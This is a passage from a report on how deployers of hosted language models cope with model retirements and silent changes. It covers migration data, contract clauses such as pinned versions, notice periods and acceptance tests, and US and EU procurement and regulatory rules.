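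A migration after the shutdown also doesn't always mean that the application had broken, although Kim's summary equates the two. Two people read a sample of 300 commits and judged that only 62% were real migrations, which Kim's 82% figure corrects for. Of the real migrations made after the shutdown, 40% were repairs to a product in use. Most of the rest were tidying up or planned changes with no mention of a fault. So about a third of all migrations were repairs to something that had already failed, which is still a problem.

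In about 8% of the real migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the application hid the error, for example by showing an apology or an empty result. One app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the furniture shop's software turns an error into "Sorry, I couldn't find your order", the shop might take weeks to realise the model is gone.

Projects that had been through an earlier model retirement were late just as often the next time, though that comparison covers only 85 projects. Code that could already switch between several models needed smaller changes but wasn't updated sooner. Developers had to edit the program itself in 94% of migrations, and only 4.5% of the matched commits mentioned evaluation or regression tests.

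These are public projects, many of them small, so the 82% may overstate the failure rate for companies with a negotiated contract and a support team. Still, notice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Kim points out that the email goes to whoever created the account, possibly a contractor who has since left. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in the model list that software can request, so the shop's program could check the date every day and alert two named employees.

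### Clauses a buyer can negotiate

Under standard terms, providers of hosted software usually supply the service "as is" and cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Promises of continued service can be narrow. For example, Google Cloud's contractual period for discontinued services applies only to listed features and services.

A public body in Europe can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which procurement experts working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The topics covered include documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and audits. Buyers are meant to attach the clauses to a larger contract, which must cover acceptance, payment and liability. A deployer worried about model changes therefore has to write the acceptance terms itself, even though they matter most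 for that concern.

The table lists clauses the furniture shop could ask for and the check that each one allows.

| Clause | What it should specify | What the shop can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Exact model name, precision, interface version and region, with no rerouting without consent | Whether the model name in each response matches the contract |
| Material change | Which components count, such as weights, precision, hidden prompts, default settings and filters | Whether the provider announced a change near the date of an alarm |
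| Advance notice | A number of days and the people who must receive it | Whether the notice came on time |
| Overlap | How long the old and new versions both run | Whether the new model does the job, by testing both in the same week |
| Acceptance test | Cases, prompt, scoring and margin | Whether the new version passes |
| Audit | Which records or weights an outside expert may inspect | Whether the named model produced a sample of answers |
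| Logs | Model version, time and server for each request, and how long the provider keeps them | Which customers a fault affected |
| Exit | Refund of prepaid fees, and the return of training examples and saved tests | Whether the shop could run its assistant elsewhere |

#### Deciding what counts as a change

"Material change" is the hardest term to define. A definition that covers only the weights leaves out faults like Anthropic's in 2025, which arose in the software around an unchanged model. But if every change counts, the provider has to send notices for every software update, and the deployer will soon stop reading them.

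In a workable compromise, the provider notifies the deployer before changing the weights, the precision, the default settings, a hidden prompt or a safety filter. For changes to the serving software, it instead keeps a dated record that the deployer can consult when something looks wrong.

The contract should cover the interface version separately from the model. The version of Anthropic's interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, including older ones that accept it under earlier versions. A deployer that had pinned only the model's name could find that its old requests fail after it upgrades to the new interface.

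#### How much notice to ask for

The shop needs at least 62 days to adapt the prompt and run a small release. Anthropic's 60 days fall just short, and the 29 days Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than half of what the shop needs. With 124 days, the shop could try a second model if the first one failed.

The notice period should start only when the shop can use the proposed successor in a region where it is allowed to process its data. Otherwise a customer in the Canadian company's position could spend most of that period waiting for a model to test.

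#### Turning an alarm into an obligation

A realistic contract clause requires the provider to respond if two separate tests both detect a change. Within five working days, the provider must either say what it changed between the two dates or confirm in writing that it changed nothing on the agreed list. Treating every alarm as a breach would be unfair, and no provider would agree to it, because the shop's monitoring will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

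Providers may not give that answer voluntarily, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they asked about suspected changes. A written denial doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, but it gives the deployer a specific statement to rely on if the provider's logs later contradict it.

The provider writes those logs itself, so a dishonest one could falsify them. If a deployer needs more than the provider's word, the contract can require attestation or let an auditor rerun a sample of answers. The shop should also make sure the contract lets it show its test results to an outside expert or a court, because some software licences restrict customers from publishing performance tests.

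Exit clauses should cover access to the deployer's tests as well as money. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its evaluation platform on November 30. A deployer that had kept its only copy of its tests there would have lost its way to compare models while OpenAI was also retiring several of them. Whatever the contract says, a deployer should keep its test cases, prompts and saved answers on its own computers.

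### Why "substantially similar performance" isn't enough

Suppose the contract lets the provider replace the shop's model with one of "substantially similar performance". In the shop's comparison on 200 cases, the new model passed slightly more than the old one, so the provider says it is at least as good. The shop replies that eight cases got worse, most of them about damaged furniture. Both statements are true, and the contract doesn't specify whether similarity depends on the total number of cases passed or on which cases got worse.

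The provider could also cite a public benchmark on which the new model does better, since the clause doesn't specify whose tasks count. Or it could test the new model at a higher reasoning effort than the shop pays for.

A clause that can settle the dispute might read: "On 1,855 cases drawn at random from the previous three months, with the customer's prompt and settings, the new version's pass rate must be no more than two percentage points below the old version's." The clause should also specify who scores the answers and how many times each model runs. The shop would set the two-point margin from the cost of a failure, as it would for any other comparison. It could also require the new version to pass every case about recalled furniture, whatever its overall pass rate.

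Even this clause does not settle who has to prove what, which can matter more than the margin. Suppose the new model is really three points worse and the two models disagree on 12% of cases.

- If the provider must show that the loss is smaller than two points, at the usual 5% error limit, the new model has about a 0.2% chance of passing.
- If the shop must show that the loss is larger than two points, at the same error limit, it will succeed only about 35% of the time. In the other 65%, the provider can keep a model that breaks the agreed limit.

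The number of cases, the margin and the model are the same in both versions. A buyer should therefore insist that the new model pass a test before the provider retires the old one, rather than accept a right to complain afterwards. The provider can fairly object that even an equally good model would fail this test 20% of the time. The parties could agree on a second test with new cases and an error limit that accounts for the retry.

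The deployer and the provider also have to decide who keeps the test cases. The provider could tune the model to pass if it sees them beforehand, but it can't check that the deployer chose them fairly without seeing any. An independent tester could hold all the cases and show the provider a random sample after each test.

### What public rules require

Public buyers and regulated industries have faced the same problem, and their rules differ in how much the supplier must hand over. Under each of the rules below, though, the organisation that uses the model in its product or work is mainly responsible for retesting it.

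| Rule | Who tests after a change | What evidence the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| US federal memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | The agency, for high-impact uses | Whatever the contract requires |
| EU AI Act | The company that puts a high-risk system on the market | Documentation of the model, and further help set out in a written agreement |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | The bank | Test results and a statement of the model's limitations |
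| FDA change control plans | The device manufacturer | Nothing directly, so the manufacturer has to secure it by contract |

#### US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-22, on buying, tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to ask vendors for notice before they add new AI features to a system. M-25-21, on use, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. High-impact uses include decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

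An agency often has no access to the model's code or weights. In that case M-25-21 allows it to test the model by sending requests and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second option provides much weaker evidence because the vendor runs the test itself.

A further memorandum from December 2025, M-26-04, has agencies ask suppliers of language models for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card. A card describes the model at release, so an agency can't use it to check whether the endpoint still behaves the same way a year later. For that, the agency has to write notice of changes and retesting into the contract.

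#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls a company that builds a product on somebody else's model a "downstream provider". Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give such companies documentation and keep it up to date, with exceptions for some open-source models. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and some information about the training data.

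The list has two gaps for a deployer that wants to detect a change. It doesn't require the developer to hand over test results, and it sets no notice period before an update. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a little, since developers that sign it agree to answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days in most cases.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that sells the system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The Act doesn't specify the details, so the company has to negotiate any notice period or right to test. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the company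 foresaw and assessed at the start don't normally count as substantial.

The furniture shop's assistant is very unlikely to be high-risk. The shop can ask for the documentation under Article 53, but it gets no right to a stable model.

#### Banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued model-risk guidance written for statistical models, such as those that predict loan defaults. The regulators told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. They expected vendors to supply test results and explain a model's limitations, and banks to compare the model's output with their own results over time. They also told banks to plan for losing access to a vendor's model.

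That last instruction fits hosted language models well, since most of Kim's projects had no such plan. But the guidance depends on a bank knowing when a vendor has issued a new version. If a language model sits behind an alias, the bank might learn of the change only from its own monitoring.

#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach to planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if they pass the tests in the plan. Other significant changes need a new submission.

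This resembles the acceptance test the shop would put in its contract, with the criteria fixed before anybody sees the results. Unlike the shop, the manufacturer also needs to control when the model changes. If a device used a hosted model and the provider replaced it without warning, the change would reach patients before the manufacturer had run the tests. A manufacturer using such a plan therefore needs a pinned version or its own copy of the weights.

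### Why providers want to keep the freedom to change

Old models take up hardware that providers want for new ones. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models, while acknowledging the downsides for customers who value a specific version and researchers who lose access. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users. The problem grows with every customer that gets its own frozen version, since each version needs servers even when it receives few requests.

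Providers also need to make urgent repairs. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and a clause requiring 90 days' notice for every change would have kept that version in service for three more months. An exception for security and safety is therefore reasonable. The shop can ask the provider to explain each use of the exception soon afterwards, so that it doesn't become a way around the notice period.

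Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, which OpenAI may offer to those who contact its sales team. A deployer can run an open-weight model for as long as it likes, but it then has to fix security problems itself.

Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, because only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to another provider. But Kim leaves out the cost of hardware for the old models. Since so few customers leave when notice is short, providers also have little commercial reason to lengthen it.

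### When a clause is hard to enforce

Large customers can bargain over these terms. A furniture shop that spends a few thousand dollars a month probably can't, and a relay may have no more control over the developer's schedule than the shop does. Small deployers can realistically only choose between providers' standard terms. A six-month minimum still counts in a provider's favor, even though OpenAI has departed from it.

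To enforce a signed clause, the shop must notice the change, show that it wasn't due to chance, and connect it to something the contract forbids. A relay that quantizes a model or diverts a small share of requests may never fail a test. If the shop has a one-in-ten chance of catching and proving a substitution, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what the relay saves to make cheating unprofitable, and a cap on liability may rule out a penalty that large.

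For a small deployer such as a shop, switching providers is often a better remedy than suing. The shop can pay monthly instead of committing to a year, and keep a second model that has passed the same refund and order-lookup tests as the first. It can then switch models based on a test result that would not satisfy a court. The second model needs retesting whenever the shop changes its prompt or that model's provider announces an update, which takes staff time even when nothing goes wrong.
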